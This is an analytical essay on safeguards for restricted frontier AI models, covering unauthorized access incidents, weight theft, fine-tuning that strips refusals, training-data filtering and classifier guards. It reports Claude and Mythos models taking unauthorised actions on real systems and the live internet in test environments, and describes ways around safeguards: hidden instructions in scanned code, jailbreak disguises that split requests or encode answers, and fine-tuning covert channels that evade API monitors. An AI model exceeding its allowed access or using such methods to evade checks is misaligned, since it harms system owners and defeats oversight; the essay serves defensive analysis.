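Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group worked out where the model was located by using what an earlier leak had revealed about Anthropic's habits. It reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said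 it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, its periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, gave more detail. According to The Next Web's account of it, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which prepare training material for AI models, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without classifiers to block biology requests. This is probably the incident Bloomberg described, since the month, model and contractors match. Nobody took the weights or reached customer data.

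Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then the model had been exposed for about two weeks. The quick response is reassuring only if the company can count on finding out about such access.

The number of people involved makes further leaks likely. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought thousands of people probably had access through the 40 or so companies that first received Mythos Preview. By June, Project Glasswing had grown from about 50 partners to 150, according to Forrester. Even if vetting establishes that a hospital or bank is honest, its employees' computers may still be infected with the kind of malware that stole Claude logins in August, and its contractors may break the rules.

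A more serious but unproven allegation is that a China-linked group gained access to Mythos. A single unnamed source said the White House acted against the model in June partly because it suspected this (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks about the export controls.

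### Products and test versions

Claude Security lets many more organisations benefit from Mythos 5.1 without individual vetting. Its customers don't get direct access to the model, and the main protection is that the product only scans code and suggests repairs. A customer could scan code that belongs to someone else, but Anthropic already lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. The added danger would come from someone getting the product to do something else, such as write an exploit, perhaps by hiding instructions in the code it scans. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how strictly Anthropic limits the product's inputs and outputs.

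Developers also need versions with fewer safeguards for their own work, because they can't properly test what a model can do if a classifier keeps interrupting. In its system card for version 5.1, Anthropic mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. That version presumably has no trained refusals either, so its weights would differ from Fable's, and it would be the worst version to lose. Outside evaluators also work with reduced safeguards. Contractors' conversations with Claude ran without the blocking biology filters too, and The Next Web's figure of 133 million unfiltered chats comes from them.

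Several accidents in 2026 showed that test versions of AI models can have little protection around them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cybersecurity safeguards in another company's test environment, where a mistake had left the internet connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access.

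Nobody was trying to misuse the models in these tests. With the safeguard layer off, containing the models depended on the test environment, and Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". It has since asked evaluators to cut test systems off from the internet by default, keep API keys out of those systems and monitor each run as it happens. At the end of August, it was still developing similar rules for the partners using Mythos 5, who had first received the model in June.

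### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weight files does not get the safeguard layer, because the classifiers, account rules and conversation logs are in separate systems on the developer's servers. Anthropic's later improvements to Fable's classifiers would not affect the copy. The stolen weights would still contain the trained refusals, but Mythos 5 writes exploits despite them, and a thief could try to remove them with further training.

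A thief would need a lot of expensive hardware to run a model of this size. That rules out most individuals, but not a government or a large company.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND described 38 distinct ways to attack a developer to get a model's weights. It concluded that protecting weights against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

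Anthropic has been fairly open about the limits of its protection. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical essay, quotes an earlier edition of the company's safety policy. The policy aimed at strong protection against most attackers, including criminal gangs, corporate spies, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that devise new methods of attack for a particular target, as well as "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", meaning employees with unusual skill or a government behind them. The essay adds that the corporate spies Anthropic promised to withstand would include any working for Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which are also major cloud companies.

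Anthropic has strengthened its defences since then. In early April 2026, it decided that its exposure was growing faster than its protection, partly because Mythos had become a worthwhile target for well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of people and programs with standing access to the systems that hold the weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it. This fail-safe default helps because a thief has to get a very large file out of Anthropic's systems. In its statement, Anthropic also names a newer danger, that its own models might break out of its systems. It does not say there which attackers the improved defences would now stop, so the statement is no reason to assume that they would stop a determined state.

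### Which risks wide release adds

To judge the decision to release Fable, we need to know which of these risks would remain if Anthropic withdrew it and kept everything else running. Something close to this happened in June, when Anthropic took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early partners, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, still had Mythos Preview. Vetted access to a model of similar strength therefore continued after the public version was withdrawn.

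Some risks exist even without a public release. Someone could steal the weights without any public product existing. Developers need internal and test versions before they can release anything, and people can misuse those versions. Anthropic could also offer vetted access to Mythos without releasing Fable, as it did with Mythos Preview. The contractors gained access two months before Fable came out.

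The added risks come through false and stolen Fable accounts, cloud platforms, other firms' products built on Fable, and distillation of Fable's answers. Claude Security runs on Mythos, but that alone does not make it an existing risk, because opening it to every Enterprise customer was itself a wide release.

Wide release makes the weights somewhat easier to steal, although a determined thief could target them without it. Serving the public takes far more machines than serving 150 organisations, and the weights have to be on all of them, probably in more data centres and within reach of more staff.

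None of the confirmed incidents involved a member of the public using Fable with its classifiers switched off. On that evidence, the first premise holds fairly well for the classifiers but poorly for the account rules. The existing risks are a reason to improve security, or not to train such a model, but they are a weak argument against Fable in particular. They also limit what Anthropic could gain by restricting the model to vetted users.

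The two groups of risks also involve different attackers. A state that can steal the weights gains little from a jailbreak of Fable, since it can run the model without safeguards. A criminal gang with a stolen credit card probably can't steal the weights or pass the vetting for Mythos, so it gets access to the model only through wide release. Closing the gang's account would only delay it, so protection against it depends mostly on the classifier guard.

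## Removing safeguards by fine-tuning, and the option of changing the weights

A stolen copy of the weights still contains the model's trained refusals, but further training can remove them cheaply. Some developers also sell further training as a service, so a customer might be able to remove the refusals without stealing the weights. The second premise of Anthropic's argument is that no customer can remove the safeguards this way.

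### Why a little training undoes a refusal

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might use it to teach a model how the firm writes contracts. As in the first stage of training, each example shifts the weights slightly to reduce the model's error. If $w$ stands for the weights and $L(w)$ for the error on the examples, each step replaces $w$ with

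$$w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

where $\nabla L(w)$ points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step.

The procedure works the same way whatever the wanted answers are. A developer can use it to reward refusals, and someone else can use it to reward compliance. The surprising part is how little training the second person needs. To see why, we can split the chance that a model gives real help with a dangerous request into three factors:

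$$P(\text{help}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries}) \times P(\text{passes the guard} \mid \text{succeeds})$$

Refusal training makes a model try to answer dangerous requests less often, but mostly doesn't change how often it succeeds when it tries. Suppose a model with no guard tries to answer 1% of dangerous requests and succeeds in 80% of those attempts. It then gives harmful help 0.8% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the share it tries to answer to 99%, it gives harmful help 79% of the time. The model has learned nothing new about viruses or software, only to attempt dangerous requests as it already does almost all harmless ones.

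Fine-tuning usually makes a thin change to a model and leaves its abilities in place underneath. Jain and colleagues (2023) called this change a "wrapper", in a passage quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). A little more training on a related task can bring a hidden ability back.

Fine-tuning can even weaken safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that training on harmless, widely used datasets also weakened refusals, though less than deliberate attempts did. Researchers then tried to build fine-tuning-resistant safeguards into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues (2024) and several other groups undid such safeguards with a few hundred training steps or fewer.

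### How dangerous OpenAI could make its own open model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and change its weights. How often such a model refuses is a poor measure of its risks, since an attacker can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore took the attacker's role before the release. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

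They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Then they tried to make it as dangerous as possible. For biology they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, and for cybersecurity they trained it on hacking exercises.

The released model scored zero on one set of long biology questions because it refused to answer them. After the extra training, it did better than human experts on the same questions. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built a dataset to address that weakness. Compared with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, it scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. It was also weaker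 than o3 in cybersecurity.

OpenAI has a "High" threshold for dangerous abilities, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that its safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the threshold in either field. This helped OpenAI decide to release the original model.

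OpenAI hardly relied on refusals in deciding to release the model, because it assumed that an attacker would remove them. The case for release was that the underlying model was too weak to do much more harm than existing ones. That argument could not justify publishing the weights of Mythos 5.

OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber shows how much fine-tuning can change a far stronger model. It scored higher on sensitive security requests, but the fine-tuning also improved its skills, so we can't attribute the higher score to fewer refusals alone.

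### Fine-tuning as a service

When a developer sells fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples and the developer runs the training on its servers. The customer uses the changed model through those servers and never receives the weights. The developer can check the examples before training and keep a classifier as a safeguard around the finished model.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, looked for a basic limit to these checks in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025). Many checks examine each training example, or each exchange with the finished model, separately. In an earlier attack by Halawi and colleagues (2024), the training examples taught a model to read and write coded messages. A monitor may be unable to decode such messages but can still detect that they are unusual, and one that Davies and colleagues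 built caught this attack easily.

In their own attack, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models to signal the answer to a harmful multiple-choice question by choosing between several ordinary replies to a harmless request. Each training example was harmless on its own, and 1,035 short examples were enough for each version of the attack. The method produced answers to questions about homemade explosives and copyright violation, and it got past both OpenAI's checks and the researchers' stricter monitor.

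A safeguard that checks each message on its own must either let these through or block honest customers too, as with the identical requests from the bank's tester and the criminal.

The attack is slow, however, because choosing one of four replies conveys only two bits of information. A program of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 4,000 replies. Davies and colleagues tested the attack only on multiple-choice questions. A single reliable answer might still be valuable to someone stuck at one step of a laboratory procedure. A developer could look for patterns across many messages, but Davies and colleagues expect this to be difficult because training sets can be very large and attackers can mix in unrelated traffic.

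### What the fine-tuning evidence means for Fable

Most of this evidence concerns safeguards inside the weights. It becomes relevant to Fable if the weights leak or if Anthropic sells fine-tuning of the model. It doesn't show that a member of the public can remove anything from Fable, because prompts don't change the weights.

It is unclear whether Anthropic offers fine-tuning of Fable. If it doesn't, the second premise holds simply because customers cannot change the weights. Anthropic can enforce this restriction exactly, as it can the account permissions that could meet Anderson's standard, because the server only has to reject every training request.

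If Anthropic offers fine-tuning, now or later, the classifier guard could stay in place, but its test results would be less informative. Those tests used the original weights, and a customer could train the new model to get answers past the guard, as Davies and colleagues did. A detector that reads the model's internal activity might also need retraining, because fine-tuning changes that activity. Selling the service only to vetted customers would reduce the danger, although stolen accounts and contractors would be a problem here too.

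Mythos 5 writes exploits despite its trained refusals, so removing the refusals would add little to the danger from exploits. The refusals matter much more for ordinary abuse, so a thief who fine-tuned them out of a stolen copy would also get a model that helped with many things Mythos 5 refuses to do.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to lower the second factor, so that the model fails even when it tries. The most direct way is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on the same kind of text, some with certain biology material included and some with it left out.

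The researchers used a language model to compile a list of indicative terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. They kept every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of them. In the strict version, they deleted all the others. In a looser version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the data for the final phase of training, and restored the harmless ones. The classifier increased the compute used for training by less than 1%.

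To measure what the filtered models didn't know, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test about viruses and laboratory techniques. Its questions are harmless but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right on that test, against 25% for guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores in other subjects did not fall.

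O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens (short pieces of text) of the kind of biology that had been filtered out. The filtered models still substantially resisted the fine-tuning after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training had lasted. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | How it works | Resistance to fine-tuning | Cost |
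|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | rewards the model for declining | OpenAI brought refusals on gpt-oss to nearly 0% | hardly affects abilities |
| Circuit breaking, a form of unlearning | scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful topics | wore off quickly, even with harmless training text | small effect on other abilities |
| TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training | prepares the model for attempts to retrain it | struggled in tests by Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) | heavy computing, garbled text and damage to unrelated abilities |
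| Data filtering | keeps the material out of training | substantial through 10,000 steps | under 1% more computing, but the developer must filter before training |

Unlearning is meant to remove an ability from a finished model, so a developer who discovers a danger late doesn't have to start again. But O'Brien and colleagues think that methods applied after training rarely change a model's knowledge deeply enough to stop fine-tuning from recovering it, and their results fit this. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles weakened circuit breaking, one such method, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The researchers also tried teaching a model false biology, but this failed and often improved its scores on the real questions.

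The filtered models resist attack well compared with the alternatives, but less well in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, and they expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The public test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder still to assemble.

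Filtered models can also use knowledge supplied in the prompt, and they did well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, so it complemented filtering, but no defence worked against fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. This weakness is less serious when the attacker could have read the passage themselves. It would be more serious with a strong model that could combine many passages into a plan.

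These were small models that answered test questions, and much larger ones might fill the gaps by reasoning from the biology left in their training data. Partial filtering may also achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. This is consistent with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove every document on the subject, because a model that has seen half the copies of a fact may still learn it.

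### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking material from a coding model

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works best for precise facts that appear in a small part of it. Filtering seems less suited to general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abusive text. Writing exploits is hard to classify because it requires some specialised knowledge, but also much of what any good programmer learns about how software works and fails.

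The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering in this field with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it announced in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training grew. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training text and to security tasks among the exercises on which it rewarded the model. It removed both before the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

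Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had not gone through this removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each version received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. The scores below combine figures from Maier's account and from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

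| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Moonshot's removal of the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, so most of that improvement did not depend on the removed material. The higher failure rate would make little difference to an attacker with a list of possible targets.

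Moonshot built the new model on Kimi K3, so the weights already contained anything K3 had learned about security, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering from the start of training. A developer who also filtered the first stage of training might get a larger reduction, but might lose more programming ability because security lessons and ordinary debugging overlap so much. Moonshot tried only one level of removal, so we cannot tell from its comparison how much more programming ability a developer would lose to get a larger reduction.

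*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company never promised a harmless model. The modest reduction makes more sense by that standard, because it brought the model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. Moonshot also argued that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old programs that get little attention.

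The standard also permits more danger as frontier models become more capable. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. They performed comparably, and neither completed the hardest range. Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach this level. Moonshot published its weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is within the four to seven months by which AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones at offensive cyber tasks.

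The model that Moonshot deliberately made less capable of hacking still matched one that Anthropic considers too dangerous to release without safeguards. Anyone who downloads Moonshot's model can fine-tune it to restore some of the hacking ability Moonshot removed. Moonshot cannot recall the copies or add a classifier to them, while Anthropic can tighten Fable's safeguards on its own servers.

### A guard or a less capable model

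A jailbreak would unlock much less if the public model had never learned to write exploits. Anthropic already relies on this idea when it sends blocked cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Ideally, the public model would combine Fable's other abilities with Opus 4.8's weaker skill at exploits, but Moonshot's result suggests that removing some security material won't produce such a model.

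The advantage against theft is limited. If nobody had trained a capable version, a thief would have nothing dangerous to take, but Anthropic wants defenders to have these abilities, so it would still have to keep a second, capable set of weights for them. Those weights would need to be on fewer machines than Fable's, which would make them easier to protect, but they would be just as useful to a thief.

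Both approaches also make the model less useful, in different ways. When a guard wrongly blocks a biologist's question, the biologist sees a notice and Anthropic can adjust the guard, as it did for Fable 5.2. A filtered model may give a worse answer without the user or the developer knowing why. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests miss. The developer may have to repeat expensive training to correct a mistake in the filter. But filtering doesn't interrupt people who never needed the missing knowledge.

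The main reason to keep dangerous abilities in the weights is to serve vetted users. With shared weights, Anthropic can give a hospital's security team Mythos by changing which safeguards apply to the team's account. A developer whose public model is less capable has to train a separate model for such customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber. That costs more, but a mistake in the public model's account settings then cannot expose the stronger abilities.

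O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to serve both trusted users and the public with one filtered model. The developer could keep the dual-use documents in a database and use an ordinary permission check to let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. This relies on a weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use the removed information when given passages that contain it. The approach would suit biology better than exploit-writing, because a model can look up a fact about a virus more easily than it can acquire years' worth of programming skill from a few documents. The public version would still need a guard, because an attacker who already had the documents could supply them too.

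A developer can use different approaches in different fields. Filtering seems most promising for narrow biological knowledge that few customers need, although nobody has published a test of it on a model as strong as Fable. In cybersecurity, the dangerous skills are much harder to separate from the programming skills that customers pay for. As long as that is true, a company that wants to sell its best programming model to everyone has to rely mainly on safeguards that detect dangerous requests.

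## How classifier guards decide and how accurate they are

Anthropic builds its detectors from a written list of what to block and what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described this method when Claude was much weaker. The safeguards around Fable still follow the method's main steps.

### From a written list to a working guard

Sharma and colleagues call the list a constitution. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals, or with making them on a larger scale. It allows listing common medicines, describing household chemicals and explaining school chemistry. Including allowed topics reduces false positives, because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might block all chemistry.

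The researchers then turn the list into training examples:

1. A version of Claude trained without refusals writes requests for each category and answers them.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples, and applies known jailbreak disguises to some of them.
3. A model that receives descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones.
4. The researchers add harmless conversations that they collected from contractors.

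They fine-tune a language model on these examples to tell forbidden content from allowed content. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

The original design used two classifiers. One checked the request before Claude answered. The other checked the answer as Claude wrote it, and after each token it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate rose above a set threshold, the system cut the answer off. The classifier had to assess unfinished text because users expect answers to appear word by word, and the system can't take back words already on the screen. During testing, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

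Sharma and colleagues tested an improved version on jailbreaks about chemical weapons, including disguises it had not been trained on. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary Claude conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

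### Reading the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two ways around this design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless material and have Claude put them together, so that the first classifier received the request only in pieces. Or the attacker could get Claude to answer in a kind of code. The second classifier did not receive the request, so it had no information about what the harmless-looking words stood for.

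Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of hard science questions right, but only 49% under one disguise the researchers tried and 32.3% under another. This difference is concerning because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the answer alongside the request. This made the code much easier to spot but raised the guard's running cost by half. To save money, they added a cheaper first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the better classifier. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there uses only a little computing and the user never notices it.

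### A detector inside the model

The cheapest first stage is a probe, a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity. As a language model processes each token, it produces thousands of numbers, called activations, at every layer of its network. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

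Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are the numbers that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The probe needs very little extra computation because the main model has already processed the text. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, on which a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with only 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion.

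The probe has to score every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Two conversations may open with the same harmless chemistry before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would lead the probe to rate that shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely harmful, so that it could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it.

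On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It flagged harmless science more often, though. Combining the two worked best because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. One likely reason is that Claude must decode a disguised request before it can answer, and the probe can detect traces of that decoding even when the separate classifier misses the request.

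In the final design, the probe checks every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, the separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The researchers ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the exchanges sent to the classifier.

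| Design | Cost, relative to the first design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, starting with a small classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But when they rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture probably accounts for little of the drop. Its main benefit was that it needed much less computation, and human testers also found fewer ways past it. If the older design added about a quarter to the computation needed to run Claude, as in the earlier paper, the new one would add less than 1%.

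### What Fable's guards block

Fable's cybersecurity guard has the same two stages. Anthropic trained it on harmful exchanges, disguised versions of them, and attacks that its automated testers generated. The company gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works with tools, because widespread abuse would depend on such tasks.

After Fable 5 came back in July, Anthropic published the four categories that the guard is meant to distinguish.

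| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's guard should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | writing exploits, testing a client's defences by breaking in, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | block |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | allow many requests, but still block a large share |
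| Benign | fixing known flaws, setting up firewalls, taking malware apart to study it | allow |

This guard does not cover some other kinds of crime, such as ordinary fraud and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics.

The guard blocks high-risk requests from professionals and criminals alike, because the text of a request usually doesn't show which of them wrote it. Anthropic plans to keep blocking these requests from both groups until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

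The two dual-use categories were especially hard to separate for Fable 5. The distinction depended partly on whether other models could find the same flaw, which a classifier can't easily tell from a request. The answer also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Fable 5.1 allows searches for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. This rule is easier to apply because a classifier can usually detect which one the user supplied. It doesn't perfectly separate defenders from attackers, because a lot of important software is open source and attackers can read that code too. Writing exploits is still prohibited.

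### How much of the harmful work they catch

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (over 99%), after an average of 27 turns out of a maximum of 300. The safeguards therefore often let a harmful task begin and stop it partway. The average doesn't show how much of the exploit the model had written before it was flagged.

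Fable 5.1's guard reached the top score on harmful examples that Anthropic collected from the prohibited and high-risk categories. The guard around the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 missed some of the harmful requests in another set, which covered searches for flaws in compiled programs. Fable 5.1's guard blocked far fewer purely defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's, but more than the guards around Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

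These results show how the guard handles requests that Anthropic could already recognise as harmful. The examples of searching for flaws came from traffic picked out by Anthropic's monitoring probes, and a language model then labelled the ones that broke the rules. If the probes missed some kind of harmful request, it would be missing from the test too. A perfect score also doesn't show whether the guard would miss one in a thousand harder examples or one in ten.

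### Why most blocks can be mistakes

When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate guard can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. The first stage escalates 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones to the second stage, which blocks 98% of the harmful requests it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. These figures are made up, but the 5% is close to what Cunningham and colleagues measured.

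| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by users | 100 | 999,900 |
| Reach the second stage | 99 | 49,995 |
| End in a block | 97 | 1,000 |
| Get through | 3 | 998,900 |

The guard misses only 3% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks only one harmless request in a thousand. But just 97 of its roughly 1,097 blocks are correct, or about 9%. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the guard blocks, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then

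$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same guard would be correct in about half of its blocks if there were ten times as many harmful requests, but in only 1% if there were a tenth as many.

A single block is therefore weak evidence against a user, and Anthropic couldn't reasonably close an account because of one. Repeated blocks are stronger evidence, but an honest security tester would also trigger many of them.

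Misses are even harder to measure. In this example, only 3 of the 998,900 or so requests that get through are harmful, so someone checking them at random would have to read about 333,000 to find one. That is impractical, so developers have to measure the miss rate on collections of known harmful requests, which may not include whatever attackers try next.

A 3% miss rate also gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success after 23 attempts. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because repeating the same wording would probably keep failing and an attacker who learns from each block would improve. Anthropic could also detect the repeated blocks through its monitoring, unless the attacker spread the attempts across false accounts.

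The low refusal rates in the research papers don't apply to Fable 5. Cunningham and colleagues reported a rate of 0.05% for a guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's safeguards covered much more and triggered in up to 5% of sessions at launch. The two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests, but Fable 5's users were clearly blocked far more often.

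### Moving the threshold

A developer can make a classifier stricter by lowering the score at which it blocks. The classifier then misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. For example, suppose that the second stage's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless requests and one for harmful requests, with the harmful curve centered on a higher score. The curves are spaced so that the middle row of the table matches the earlier example.

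| Second-stage threshold | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: catches 90% | 11 | about 120 | 43% |
| Medium: catches 98% | 3 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| Low: catches 99.5% | 1.5 | about 3,100 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium stops about 8 more harmful requests and adds roughly 110 false positives for each extra one stopped. Lowering it again stops only 1.5 more and adds about 1,400 false positives for each. That may still be worthwhile if a single harmful request that gets through could be catastrophic. Even blocking everything that reaches the second stage would miss one harmful request, because the first stage never escalated it.

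Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false positives they could accept, then tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within that limit. Their earlier prototype, which had no such limit, was hard to jailbreak but refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic.

Anthropic was not aiming for such a strict limit when it launched Fable 5. The fallback makes the many false positives easier to justify, because the user usually still gets an answer.

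Anthropic also argues that the wide safety margin limits the damage from small jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the guard may only get an answer to a request inside the margin, which was probably harmless anyway. This argument is good for requests near the boundary, but less convincing for a clever disguise, which could make a very dangerous request look like one far outside the margin. A wider margin can also block more harmless requests, and the classifier that Anthropic added after the June suspension flagged more harmless coding requests.

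Developers can also reduce false positives by improving the classifier or changing what it should block. Anthropic did both in biology in August 2026. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment on it, and trained a new classifier. Anthropic reported that biology requests then triggered the fallback about 85% less often. Fable 5 could now help people understand their symptoms or laboratory results, but it still handed work in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the fallback.

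Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "generally" still catch harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate. Much of the improvement probably added little risk, since the original guard had blocked almost the entire field. But without the miss rate, we can't tell whether the new classifier also lets slightly more dangerous requests through.

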